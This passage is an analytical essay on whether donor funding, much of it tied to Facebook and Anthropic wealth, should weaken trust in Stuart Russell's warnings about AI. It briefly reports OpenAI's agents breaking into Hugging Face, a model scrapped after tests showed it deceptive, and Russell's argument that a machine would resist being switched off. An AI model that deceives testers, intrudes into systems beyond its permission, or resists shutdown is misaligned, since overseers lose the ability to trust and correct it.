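GiveWell also consulted people besides him. It had published notes of a talk nine days earlier with Tom Mitchell, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Staff talked more often with two scientific advisers, Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who was then a researcher at the Chinese technology company Baidu. In 2013 both men had joined Holden Karnofsky, who would later run Open Philanthropy, for a discussion with the Machine Intelligence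 Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that had been warning about AI for years. Amodei later worked at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic.

### Facebook money and a grant to OpenAI

Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, which funded CHAI's grants, came from Facebook. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) estimates their remaining fortune at $20 billion, while a comparison in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* implies about half that.

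Facebook's parent company, Meta, now builds large AI models, so a critic could call Moskovitz's Facebook fortune industry money. But Moskovitz left Facebook in 2008, and the company had no obvious use for a Berkeley center whose founder thought the standard way of building AI was unsafe. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist for years, was one of Russell's best-known opponents.

Open Philanthropy's dealings with OpenAI are closer to what critics have in mind. In March 2017, seven months after the CHAI launch grant, it recommended $30 million over three years to OpenAI, more than five times what CHAI had received. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and neither the couple nor their foundation owns a stake in it. Open Philanthropy (2017) said the grant was mainly meant to gain a close working relationship with an organisation at the forefront of AI. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and planned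 to visit about once a week.

The explanation ended by disclosing that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties also matter for CHAI, because Open Philanthropy's forecast for the center depended partly on whether at least one technical advisor thought well of it, and by 2017 two of those advisors worked for an AI developer.

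Staff also wrote that they often hesitated to provide too much of one organisation's budget. They were comfortable with OpenAI because it had other money, which they said was "less true of other grantees in this space to date". They didn't name those grantees, but the remark fits CHAI.

Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy when it chose to fund Russell. He sat on OpenAI's board until 2021 and joined Anthropic in early 2025, according to Fortune (2025). By then he had married Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Anthropic is one of the companies Russell wants governments to restrain.

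### The stake in Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the Amodeis, founded Anthropic in 2021. Moskovitz invested in its first funding round that year, which raised $124 million. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a *New York Times* article about the investment. Moskovitz also served as a board observer, which allowed him to attend meetings but not vote. In early 2025 he and Tuna transferred their shares to a nonprofit, which their spokesman declined to name, so that they would not profit personally from a sale.

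Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic writing on X, claimed that the shares are in Good Ventures' foundation, make up most of its portfolio and grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. The couple have not confirmed this. If it is true, the foundation that pays CHAI's grants owns billions of dollars of shares in an AI company. If the shares are somewhere else, the proceeds will presumably still go to causes the couple favor. The transfer means they cannot profit personally from the shares, but a rising share price still gives them more to give away.

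The donors' stake in Anthropic can't explain most of the money for CHAI. Open Philanthropy recommended CHAI's renewal in January 2021, months before Anthropic's first funding round. Only the $600,000 it added in 2024 and the last two BERI grants came after the investment, and together they make up about a tenth of the total. The timing would be a weaker defense of Russell if CHAI's funding were renewed after January 2026, since that would be the first large award to CHAI from donors with a fortune in Anthropic shares.

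The same issue arises with CHAI's second-largest listed donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, CSER and FLI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, and his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety.

### Giving that follows the share price

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company's value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, but had slipped closer to $1 trillion nine days later (Nolan 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). At $1 trillion, the founders' pledge would be worth about $75 billion. That $37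 billion drop is more than four times what Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014.

The promise isn't legally binding, and many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Much of the money would also go to causes such as global health and animal welfare. Still, AI safety groups expect to receive a lot of it. Before the listing, Berger estimated that donors could spend around $40 billion a year if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public and their new philanthropists gave away a tenth of their assets annually. He expected Coefficient Giving to be one channel among many, and when Smith raised the impression that it was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger said it definitely wasn't. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university center that studies philanthropy, that Coefficient Giving's other donors supplied more than $200 million in 2025.

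Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, worries that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is turning into "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. Stan's example is Redwood Research, which helped OpenAI analyze how its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and which had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving made that grant before the listings and had been funded mainly by Facebook money, so the example is better evidence of Redwood's reliance on one funder than of reliance on AI shares. But the shift toward AI money has begun. Berger said in July that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to the expected new money.

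Other critics think donors with AI shares will avoid groups that threaten those shares. Transformer quoted an EA Forum user who expected such donors to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". It also reported an accusation by Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, that Coefficient Giving had refused to fund her organisation because it served Anthropic's interests. A rejected applicant isn't a neutral witness, and funders reject most applications for many reasons. Some grantees take precautions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Transformer itself gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving and published the criticism with a disclosure, so at least one recipient was willing to risk displeasing its main donor.

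Effective altruism lost a big donor in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed and groups that had counted on grants from his foundation didn't get them. FTX had also put $500 million into Anthropic, and the sale of that stake raised $884 million, which went toward repaying customers. Anthropic sells a real product, so donors whose wealth comes from its shares are less likely to stop giving suddenly or to have their gifts clawed back, but a center with one main funder would still suffer if that funder's shares fell.

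### Donors who gain from AI and a professor who wants it restrained

Russell wants governments to put strict limits on the most powerful AI systems. Such limits would delay products and raise costs for companies like Anthropic, which would tend to lower the value of their shares and leave the donors less to give away. An investor who wanted to protect that stake would have little reason to fund his center, so the simplest charge of industry influence gets the incentives backwards.

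Bass's answer to this is regulatory capture, in which companies end up benefiting from the rules meant to control them. In his account, alarm about AI makes the models sound impressive and leads to rules that established companies can live with, and Anthropic's rising value then pays for more alarm. This is most plausible for rules such as licensing or mandatory tests, which a trillion-dollar company can afford and a small rival might not be able to. Bass aimed the argument at METR and a journalism charity, and it fits Russell less well, because the 2023 open letter Russell signed asked for a pause in training the most powerful systems, which would hit the leading companies first.

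Moskovitz has now said much the same in public. At the time of the listing, he told the *New York Times* that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. He risked little by saying so, since he no longer held the shares. But if he means it, his opinions conflict with his investments, and Russell agrees with the opinions. Someone who wanted to please Moskovitz would say roughly what Russell says. The charge that AI companies have bought Russell is therefore weak, but it is still fair to say that he depends on people who share his beliefs.

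Donors' ties to Anthropic could still make their grantees gentler with that company than with others. The wider AI safety field continues to criticize it, though. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, including a former employee who had resigned over safety. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Russell directed his own complaint about "Russian roulette" at the companies in the race as a group. It would be a bad sign if he began to exempt Anthropic while his center was taking money from its shareholders, but he isn't known to have done so.

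## What critics infer from the money

The best-known critics of AI safety funding attack a network of donors and organisations and rarely mention Russell or CHAI, so anyone who wants to use CHAI's grants against him has to make most of the argument themselves. The critics' evidence is mostly totals of what a few donors have given and lists of who has worked with, spoken to or taken money from whom. CHAI's main funder is central to the network they describe, so whatever they prove about the network should apply to Russell too.

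### How the critics reach their totals

The most detailed counts come from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who usually works by checking people's backgrounds. For example, Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, objected that a documentary placed the campaigner Tristan Harris midway between the alarmed and the enthusiastic, although FLI had given his organisation $500,000 for policy work and messaging on existential risk.

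In December 2023 she put the total since 2014 at half a billion dollars. In Techdirt's *2023* she said she had used the websites of effective altruist organisations and two public databases of grants. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation, the FTX Future Fund. Her total left out work on jobs, privacy, fairness and disinformation.

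A year later her total was $1.6 billion, largely because she had begun to count FLI, which had turned a gift of cryptocurrency tokens into $665 million. In one post, saved in an online bookmark collection called *Test Information Space*, she added the $665 million to two existing totals, $500 million and $883 million, and got about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. By October 2026 her total had reached $2.879 billion, with about $2.03 billion of it from Coefficient Giving.

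These totals mix grants that Open Philanthropy made with the $665 million that FLI received and could spend over many years. Any part of that money still unspent hasn't funded anyone's warnings. A tally that includes both FLI's whole fortune and the grants FLI makes from it counts the same dollars twice. This could happen with Russell's funding, since Open Philanthropy gave money to FLI and FLI gave about $340,000 to Russell. Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt articles don't explain how she handles such overlaps.

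Announced grants can also differ from paid ones. The FTX Future Fund pledged up to $250,000 for a survey of AI researchers, but FTX went bankrupt and the fund never paid. Weiss-Blatt reported this herself, but a count based on announcements would include the pledge. Her figure of $780 million for Open Philanthropy in 2024 also combined three of its programs, two of which covered global catastrophic risks in general. She regards the three as different names for the same thing, though some of that money presumably went to work on risks other than AI.

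Correcting all this would lower the totals, but they would still be very large. Scholars also accept that the network exists. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff treat the donors who try to prevent AI disasters as a distinct philanthropic sector.

Open Philanthropy made the CHAI grants under its program on risks from advanced AI, so they belong in any total of this kind. But together with the BERI money they come to only about $20.7 million, or 1% of the $2.03 billion, so the size of the network has almost no bearing on how much Russell depends on it. The useful measure of his dependence is Open Philanthropy's share of CHAI's traceable outside money, which was more than four-fifths. The critics don't calculate that share.

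The largest figure comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. It adds $5.9 billion already spent to $37.8 billion in public commitments, so about 86% of the total hasn't been given yet. The commitments appear to rest mainly on the promise by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their shares. That promise isn't legally binding, and the money needn't go to AI safety.

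The $5.9 billion also covers more than AI safety. It includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, almost twice what Weiss-Blatt counts for AI risk, so it probably includes grants for other causes. The group separately reports $611 million in political giving, 99.8% of it to Democrats. The donors include Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an enthusiastic investor in AI. The *New York Post* repeated the $611 million figure and described the money as going to candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations. Pixel Envy's blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the article "deceptive even for them".

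### From totals to networks

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* made a more careful case by tracing Open Philanthropy's money to specific recipients. It reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute, a nonprofit that places technology experts in government. Horizon fellows worked for four senators involved in AI legislation. Open Philanthropy also gave the RAND Corporation $15.5 million that spring for research on AI and biosecurity. It had given $97 million, more than four times CHAI's total, to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which relied on it for almost all its money.

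Politico reported that Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Russell's university, feared that lawmakers would neglect harms such as bias and misinformation. She also thought that licenses for advanced AI would protect the leading companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Politico also quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who complained, "It's all kind of hidden."

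Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the organisation also funded people who didn't share its concerns about catastrophe, and that it was "misguided" to think that money motivated the funder, its donors or its grantees. He argued that licensing would burden the richest companies most. This is a fair answer to a charge of greed, but Raji and Venkatasubramanian were mostly worried about what the funder believed. On that point the reporters had found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider fellows "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but that fellows didn't need any particular worldview. The wording suggests a mild preference, weaker than the one Open Philanthropy recorded when it chose Russell.

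Even people close to Open Philanthropy disagree about how wide a range of work it will fund. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI policy grants, complained in *lukeprog's quick takes*, an EA Forum thread, that misconceptions about its AI grants were spreading among effective altruists. Readers then debated whether Good Ventures would fund right-of-center policy work at all.

The complaint about hidden money doesn't fit Russell well, because CHAI lists Open Philanthropy as a sponsor and the grant pages are public. But a radio presenter who introduces him as a Berkeley professor won't usually mention the grants.

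David Sacks made the broadest accusation in November 2025, when he was President Trump's AI czar. Relying on Weiss-Blatt's research, he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires who had spent more than $1 billion. As evidence that the spending had worked, he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides nonprofit funding, so the poll can't show that the money caused the gap.

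Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that much of its work focuses on science and technology because they have greatly improved people's lives, and that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also bring "unprecedented risks". It added that leaders across the political spectrum share this view. The reply makes it hard to call the funder an enemy of technology, but it doesn't answer Sacks's main charge, because a successful publicity campaign would also produce such agreement among leaders.

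Polling about what worries people is better evidence against Sacks. In polling by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now promote AI safety, the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, after job losses and damage to relationships (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Existential risk may still trouble many people, but it is unlikely to be the main source of their distrust. Weiss-Blatt agrees on this point. One of the newsletter posts listed in Reletter's *AI PANIC* describes years of "human extinction" messages that failed to resonate with the public.

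A narrower version of Sacks's claim is more plausible. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the donors gave money to elite institutions for a decade, and that this gave AI safety people a path into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Russell advises legislators and ministers, so this version applies to him more than a claim about public opinion does.

In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) inferred a premeditated campaign from personal ties. The article appeared in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. That July, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. Wang cited the backgrounds of the people whose nonprofits helped organise the letter. One had an account on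 the EA Forum and had spoken at EA Global in 2016. Another had donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group funded mainly by Anthropic.

By this standard Russell is also part of the campaign, since he sat on a panel at EA Global in 2015. Ties like these show that people know each other, and perhaps that they agree, but proving a plan would take other evidence, such as messages or instructions. Wang also has to explain why 1,300 people would ask the government to slow down the companies that pay their salaries.

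Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, came closest to describing someone in Russell's position. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) compares supporters of AI regulation to supporters of Prohibition, who included Baptists acting out of conviction and bootleggers who profited from the ban. He wrote that AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers are "paid to be doomers", and that people who receive salaries or grants to spread panic are probably bootleggers. That description seems to fit a professor with a grant-funded center on AI risk, but Andreessen offered no way to tell whether the funding caused a person's concern or followed from it. Berkeley had employed Russell for three decades before CHAI opened.

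Liberals ask about the sources of the alarm too, as in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* from October 2026.

| Critic | Main claim | Is Russell or CHAI named? |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt | A few donors built the movement from the top down | Not in her Techdirt articles on AI |
| Politico | Open Philanthropy's money shaped AI policy in Washington | No |
| Andreessen | Some risk experts are paid to be alarmed | No |
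| Sacks | Donors manufactured distrust of AI | Not in Roytburg's account |
| Bull Moose Project | Donors and Anthropic run a political machine | Not in its summary |
| Wang | Effective altruists coordinated calls for a slowdown | Not among the organisers Wang traces |

None of these critics makes a case against Russell in particular. OpenAI did attack him by name in court, but it was trying to win a lawsuit.

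### What the critics stand to gain

Several critics have more money at stake than Russell does, including Sacks, a venture capitalist. In late November 2025 the *New York Times* published a long profile of his conflicts of interest in the White House. *David Sacks and the Entire American Tech Stack Win!* (emptywheel, 2025) summarised it as a series of decisions that might not benefit the country, including sharing AI technology with the United Arab Emirates. Sacks's spokesperson told the *Times* that he only wanted American technology to win.

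Andreessen defended David Sacks as "a credit to our nation", according to Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley Ghouls Melt Down Over Report on David Sacks Business Conflicts*. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee that began with more than $100 million and aims to discourage AI regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the committee raised nothing in the quarter before the midterm elections, while committees on the safety side had become a major source of campaign money. Transformer, which published that article, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which readers should also take into account.

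The other critics' interests are less obviously financial. The Bull Moose Project wants the federal government to override state AI laws, and its report supports that campaign. Raji and Venkatasubramanian study present-day harms, which they think are neglected because of the focus on existential risk. Weiss-Blatt's newsletter is free, but she has spent years documenting what she calls panic and would lose standing if the danger proved real, just as Russell would if it did not.

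These interests are a reason to check the critics' claims, and most of the basic ones hold up when checked. Anyone can look up the grants. The weak point is inferring from the grants how much to trust a particular scientist.

### The argument as premises

Applied to Russell, the critics' argument would run roughly like this:

1. Open Philanthropy has been the main funder of Russell's center.
2. Open Philanthropy believes that AI could cause a catastrophe and prefers to fund people who take that possibility seriously.
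3. Funding of this kind makes a scientist more likely to warn of catastrophe even if there is no danger.
4. Russell's warnings are therefore weaker evidence of danger than the same warnings from a scientist without such funding.
5. People can therefore dismiss what he says about AI.

Premise 1 is true for CHAI's first decade, but no published grant shows that the dependence continued after January 2026. Premise 2 is also true. The write-up of the launch grant shows the preference, and Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, its 2026 appeal for people to start AI safety projects, opens with "The world is not ready for transformative AI."

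Most of the disagreement is about premise 3, which a funding map can't settle because influence and selection would both produce the same map. The maps also contain cases that funding doesn't easily explain, such as Stop AI, a small protest group that believes AI will kill everyone. Weiss-Blatt described it as a group of volunteers without the billionaires' funding that supports much of the movement. So people can reach the most extreme version of the view without a grant, though money could still make moderate people more alarmed or keep alarmed people from changing their minds. Evidence about Russell would have to come from his own record, and findings on funding bias elsewhere in science could suggest how large an effect to expect.

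Point 4 follows from point 3, but how much to discount Russell's word depends on the size of the effect. Point 5 doesn't follow, because the discount can be small and Russell also offers arguments.

### Choosing between experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered disputes like this one, in which a layperson hears two experts disagree and can't judge the technical evidence. He listed five things the layperson can still use: the arguments the experts give in their debate, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified people think of each one's expertise, each one's interests and biases, and each one's past record of being right.

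Critics are therefore entitled to bring up the grants. Goldman thought an expert's interests matter even when the expert is sincere, because they can bias honest opinions too. All else being equal, a listener who can't follow a technical dispute may reasonably trust an expert with no stake over one with a clear stake.

But Goldman asks which of two experts to believe, so the listener has to examine both. Yann LeCun, for example, opposed Russell while drawing a salary from Meta. By the medical committee's standards, his conflict is more severe than Russell's, because Open Philanthropy's grants went to a university. Someone who discounts Russell for his funding but takes LeCun at full value applies the test to only one side. After discounting both, the listener has to rely more on the other four kinds of evidence.

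Goldman also pointed out that a whole field can share a bias, which makes agreement within it weaker evidence than it seems. This supports the critics' case better than anything about Russell alone, because Open Philanthropy set out to build AI safety into a field. It also applies to the AI industry, where thousands of researchers have salaries and shares that depend on the technology's success.

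### How much a grant should weaken a warning

To see what a discount does, suppose a professor would warn the public with probability 0.8 if AI were dangerous and with probability 0.2 if it weren't, because even honest experts make mistakes. The warning is then four times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of danger, or odds of 1 to 9, should now have odds of 4 to 9, or about 31%.

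If funding makes the professor readier to raise false alarms, the chance that he warns when there is no danger might rise from 0.2 to 0.4. His warning would then be only twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The same listener should move from 10% to odds of 2 to 9, or about 18%.

Funding has halved the strength of the evidence, but the warning should still make the listener more worried. It would become worthless only if the probability of the professor warning about a safe technology rose to 0.8, the same as for a dangerous one. People who say that a funded scientist's word is worthless are claiming that the two probabilities are equal. Nobody has measured these probabilities for Russell, and the critics haven't tried to estimate them.

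Selection works differently. Suppose the professor warned people in 2014, and a funder chose him in 2016 because of that warning. The grant can't have changed how likely he was to speak up two years earlier, so the first warning still favors danger by 4 to 1. This matches Russell's situation fairly well, since GiveWell's notes record his concerns in February 2014. The ratio holds as long as the listener had a reason to ask him in particular, such as his textbook. If the listener had only asked the funder to name a worried professor, the professor would be worried whether or not the danger was real.

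Warnings from a whole group are similarly unsurprising when a funder has chosen the group. If ten professors reach their views independently, and a listener asks all ten and hears ten warnings, the ten ratios of four multiply to 1,048,576, which is overwhelming evidence of danger. Suppose instead that the funder looks through a larger number of professors, picks ten who are worried and helps them to be heard. The listener knows how many professors the funder looked through, but hears nothing about the views of the rest.

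| Professors the funder looked through | How far ten warnings favor danger |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,048,576 to 1 |
| 20 | About 385 to 1 |
| 100 | About 1 to 1 |

Suppose that, of 100 professors, about 80 would be worried if the danger were real and about 20 if it weren't. Either way, the funder can easily find ten worried professors to support, so a listener who hears only those ten learns almost nothing about whether the danger is real. All ten may be sincere, and the grants may not have changed anything they say.

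Real scientists also read the same papers and talk to each other, so even ten unfunded warnings would never provide million-to-one evidence. Goldman similarly argued that if a disciple repeats whatever his teacher says, true or false, the disciple's agreement adds no evidence beyond the teacher's word.

Open Philanthropy's staff knew of no comparably senior academic with Russell's focus, which is some evidence about who else it could have chosen. Someone who heard only from Russell and his fellow grantees would not know how unusual he was. But the silence of other senior academics is weak evidence that there was no danger from AI, since many of them had probably never studied the question.

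The critics therefore have a good reply to anyone who claims a consensus by counting experts at organisations funded by Coefficient Giving, but a much weaker case against Russell's own testimony.

### Testimony and argument

The funding is a reason to discount claims that people accept on Russell's authority, but not arguments they can check for themselves. One such argument is his reasoning about why a machine with an incomplete objective would resist being switched off. Whether it is sound doesn't depend on who funds his center. To refute it, a critic would need to show, for instance, that engineers can correct a bad objective as they go along, or that useful machines needn't pursue fixed objectives.

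Wealthy people's belief in a risk isn't an argument for it, but Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that their belief "isn't an argument against it" either.

Some of what Russell tells the public rests on his judgment. When he compares the AI race to Russian roulette, he implies a substantial chance of disaster, and listeners can't work out that chance from the story of King Midas. Most people have to take some expert's word on how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it could come and whether companies can prevent it, so Russell's funding is a reason to give his claims on those questions less weight.

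Weiss-Blatt criticized both the source and the data of a survey of AI researchers that the FTX Future Fund had promised to support. Campaigners cited the survey as proof that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction. She objected that the group that ran it, AI Impacts, had close ties to the existential risk movement, and compared this to an anti-vaccine activist studying vaccine safety. Those ties are a reason to check the survey carefully, and she also examined its data. Only 17% of the researchers contacted had replied, and only 162 of the 738 respondents had answered the question about losing control of AI, 81 of whom put the probability at 10% or higher. Those numbers limit what anyone can conclude from the survey, regardless of who ran it.

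## Russell's warnings before and after the grants

Russell has written about the dangers of AI since 1995, so readers can compare his statements from before the launch grant of August 2016 with his later ones. His account of why AI is dangerous has changed little since 2014. His policy demands have become much tougher, but nearly all of that change has come since March 2023, more than six years after the launch grant and about four months after ChatGPT's release.

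### Before August 2016

The first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) has a short section near the end titled "What if we do succeed?", in which Russell and Norvig raised the question without offering much of an answer. In the second edition (2003), they listed risks of success ranging from people losing their jobs to the end of the human race, and warned that "the wrong hands might belong to the technology itself". In the third edition, dated 2010, they explained how hard it is to give a machine the right objective and cited Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Outsiders can't tell which of the two drafted these passages, but Russell put his name to the possibility of extinction 13 years before CHAI existed.

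In April 2014 Russell wrote an article for the Huffington Post with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, prompted by a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but that it "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They compared humanity to people who hear that a superior alien civilization will land in a few decades and do nothing to prepare. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few nonprofits was studying the problem. The nonprofits they named included CSER, which Russell advised, and FLI, which Tegmark had just co-founded.

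Russell gave the fullest early version of his argument in a November 2014 comment for Edge.org, a website where scientists debate each other. He wrote that the worry was "not spooky emergent consciousness" but machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of the wrong goal. He argued that human values are hard to write down, and that a capable machine would resist being switched off and would gather resources, since these help with almost any task. He credited these arguments partly to Bostrom and to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He therefore took ideas from people in and around the AI safety movement, but did so before its donors paid him anything.

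Thousands of people, including Norvig and the founders of DeepMind, signed FLI's open letter on research priorities in January 2015. They asked for more research on AI that is safe as well as capable, on the principle that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". FLI gave Russell a grant later that year.

Russell did not ask governments to restrict AI in any of these documents. On Edge.org he wrote that nobody in the field wanted regulation of basic research, which seemed to him "both infeasible and misdirected". He made an exception for weapons, and in July 2015 he signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons that choose their own targets.

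### Why he thinks AI is dangerous

*Human Compatible* (2019), the book whose publicity Open Philanthropy helped fund, largely expands the Edge.org comment and includes his remedy, machines that stay uncertain about what people want. The fourth edition of the textbook (2020) added the same criticism of fixed objectives to its first chapter. The first of his BBC Reith Lectures, broadcast in December 2021, was titled "The Biggest Event in Human History", a phrase from the 2014 article. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

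*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, given to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, reuses his old illustrations. One is the aliens from 2014, who now announce their arrival by email and get an out-of-office reply. Another is a story from Edge.org about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could release it. Repeating a story for nine years doesn't prove that it's right, but it makes it hard to argue that a funder who arrived in 2016 told Russell what to say.

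The King Midas story doesn't apply directly to large language models, because developers train them first to imitate human writing, not to pursue an objective that somebody wrote down. Russell told the senators that the situation with these models was worse, because a model that imitates people may pick up human goals, such as persuading someone or winning their love, and nobody can look inside to see which ones it has.

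Russell's reasoning was open to evidence, though a critic could say that his conclusion seems to stay the same however the technology changes, as one would expect from someone whose center depends on it. Some of what has happened since favors his reasoning. In October 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model after tests showed that it was deceptive. Russell commented in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, "I think it's about time". The tests don't show that the model learned to deceive by imitating people, so they support his worry better than his explanation of it.

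### How likely and how soon

Russell has become more emphatic about the likelihood of disaster, though rarely more precise. In 2014 he argued that people should act on any convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" of disaster. In July 2023 he told the senators that continuing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people in every relevant way, "is likely to lead to unacceptable risk" at the current level of safety. On 6 December, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he wrote to a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" that this "presents an unacceptable risk". The December text is a condensed version of the July one, so the firmer wording may just be the result of editing.

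Russell came closest to giving a number for the risk of extinction in a December 2025 interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). He reasoned that if people accept a one in ten million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown, they should accept a chance of extinction no higher than one in 100 million to one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Multiplying the matching ends of those ranges gives a risk of about one in 1,000 either way. The same article included estimates of the chance of catastrophe from the chief executives of Google, Sundar Pichai (10%), and Anthropic, Dario Amodei (25%). On the face of it, Russell was less pessimistic than the two executives, though their figures have no time limit and his is apparently per year.

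Two months later he talked about Russian roulette, where one bullet in six chambers means a chance of about 17%. He presumably didn't intend that as an estimate. Still, the two remarks imply very different levels of risk, and this vagueness is a better reason to be careful with his testimony than any change over time.

For years, Russell was one of the less alarmed people in the debate about when superintelligent AI would arrive. At a private session at Davos in January 2015, he guessed that it would probably arrive in his children's lifetime. Open Philanthropy was more alarmed. In May 2016, three months before the CHAI grant, Karnofsky put the chance of AI transforming the world within 20 years at 10% or more. After three years of funding, Russell suggested in *Human Compatible* that superintelligent AI was about 80 years away, and called this considerably more conservative than the typical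 AI researcher's view. The two men were forecasting slightly different things, but Russell publicly expected the danger later than his funder feared it.

He was also cautious before the Senate. He testified that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the previous year thought AGI was much closer than they used to, but he doubted that more data and computing power would be enough to reach it. People had built a detector for gravitational waves from over a billion light years away, and he saw no sign of how a language model could do anything comparable. He thought AI still needed several conceptual breakthroughs, for example in planning over long periods. A witness trying to frighten senators on a donor's behalf would have had no reason to volunteer these doubts. The December statement omits the doubt about data and computing power, although it describes language models as only one piece of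 the puzzle.

By 2026 he was talking about much shorter periods. Daily Baltic reported his warning that freely downloadable models could within a year pose a threat comparable to handing weapons to billions of people. That forecast is about people misusing AI rather than machines escaping control, so it doesn't directly replace the 80 years. The control problem had come closer as well. AInauten's *Will it take a ‘Chernobyl-scale disaster’ for us to regulate AI?* summarizes his June Guardian column, which was about early signs at Anthropic of AI systems finding ways to improve themselves.

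### What he asks governments to do

The biggest change is in his policy demands.

| Date | Document | What Russell asked for or supported |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Edge.org comment | New goals for AI research, without regulation of basic research |
| January 2015 | FLI open letter | More research on safe and beneficial AI |
| October 2019 | *Human Compatible* | AI that defers to people; a ban on AI research would not work |
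| March 2023 | FLI pause letter | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| July 2023 | Senate testimony | Licenses for AI providers, a new federal agency, withdrawal of unsafe systems |
| December 2023 | Senate forum statement | Proof of safety from developers before release |
| April 2024 | Article in *Science* | A ban on building certain highly capable planning systems |
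| October 2025 | FLI statement on superintelligence | Prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| September 2026 | Guardian article | Government certification before launch, however long it takes |

In 2019 Russell's objection to a ban was practical. He wrote that progress towards AGI happens on whiteboards and that nobody knows in advance which equations to forbid. By 2023 progress depended on huge training runs that only a few companies could afford, and a government can find and stop a training run much more easily than an idea. So part of his change of position follows from applying his earlier reasoning to the new facts.

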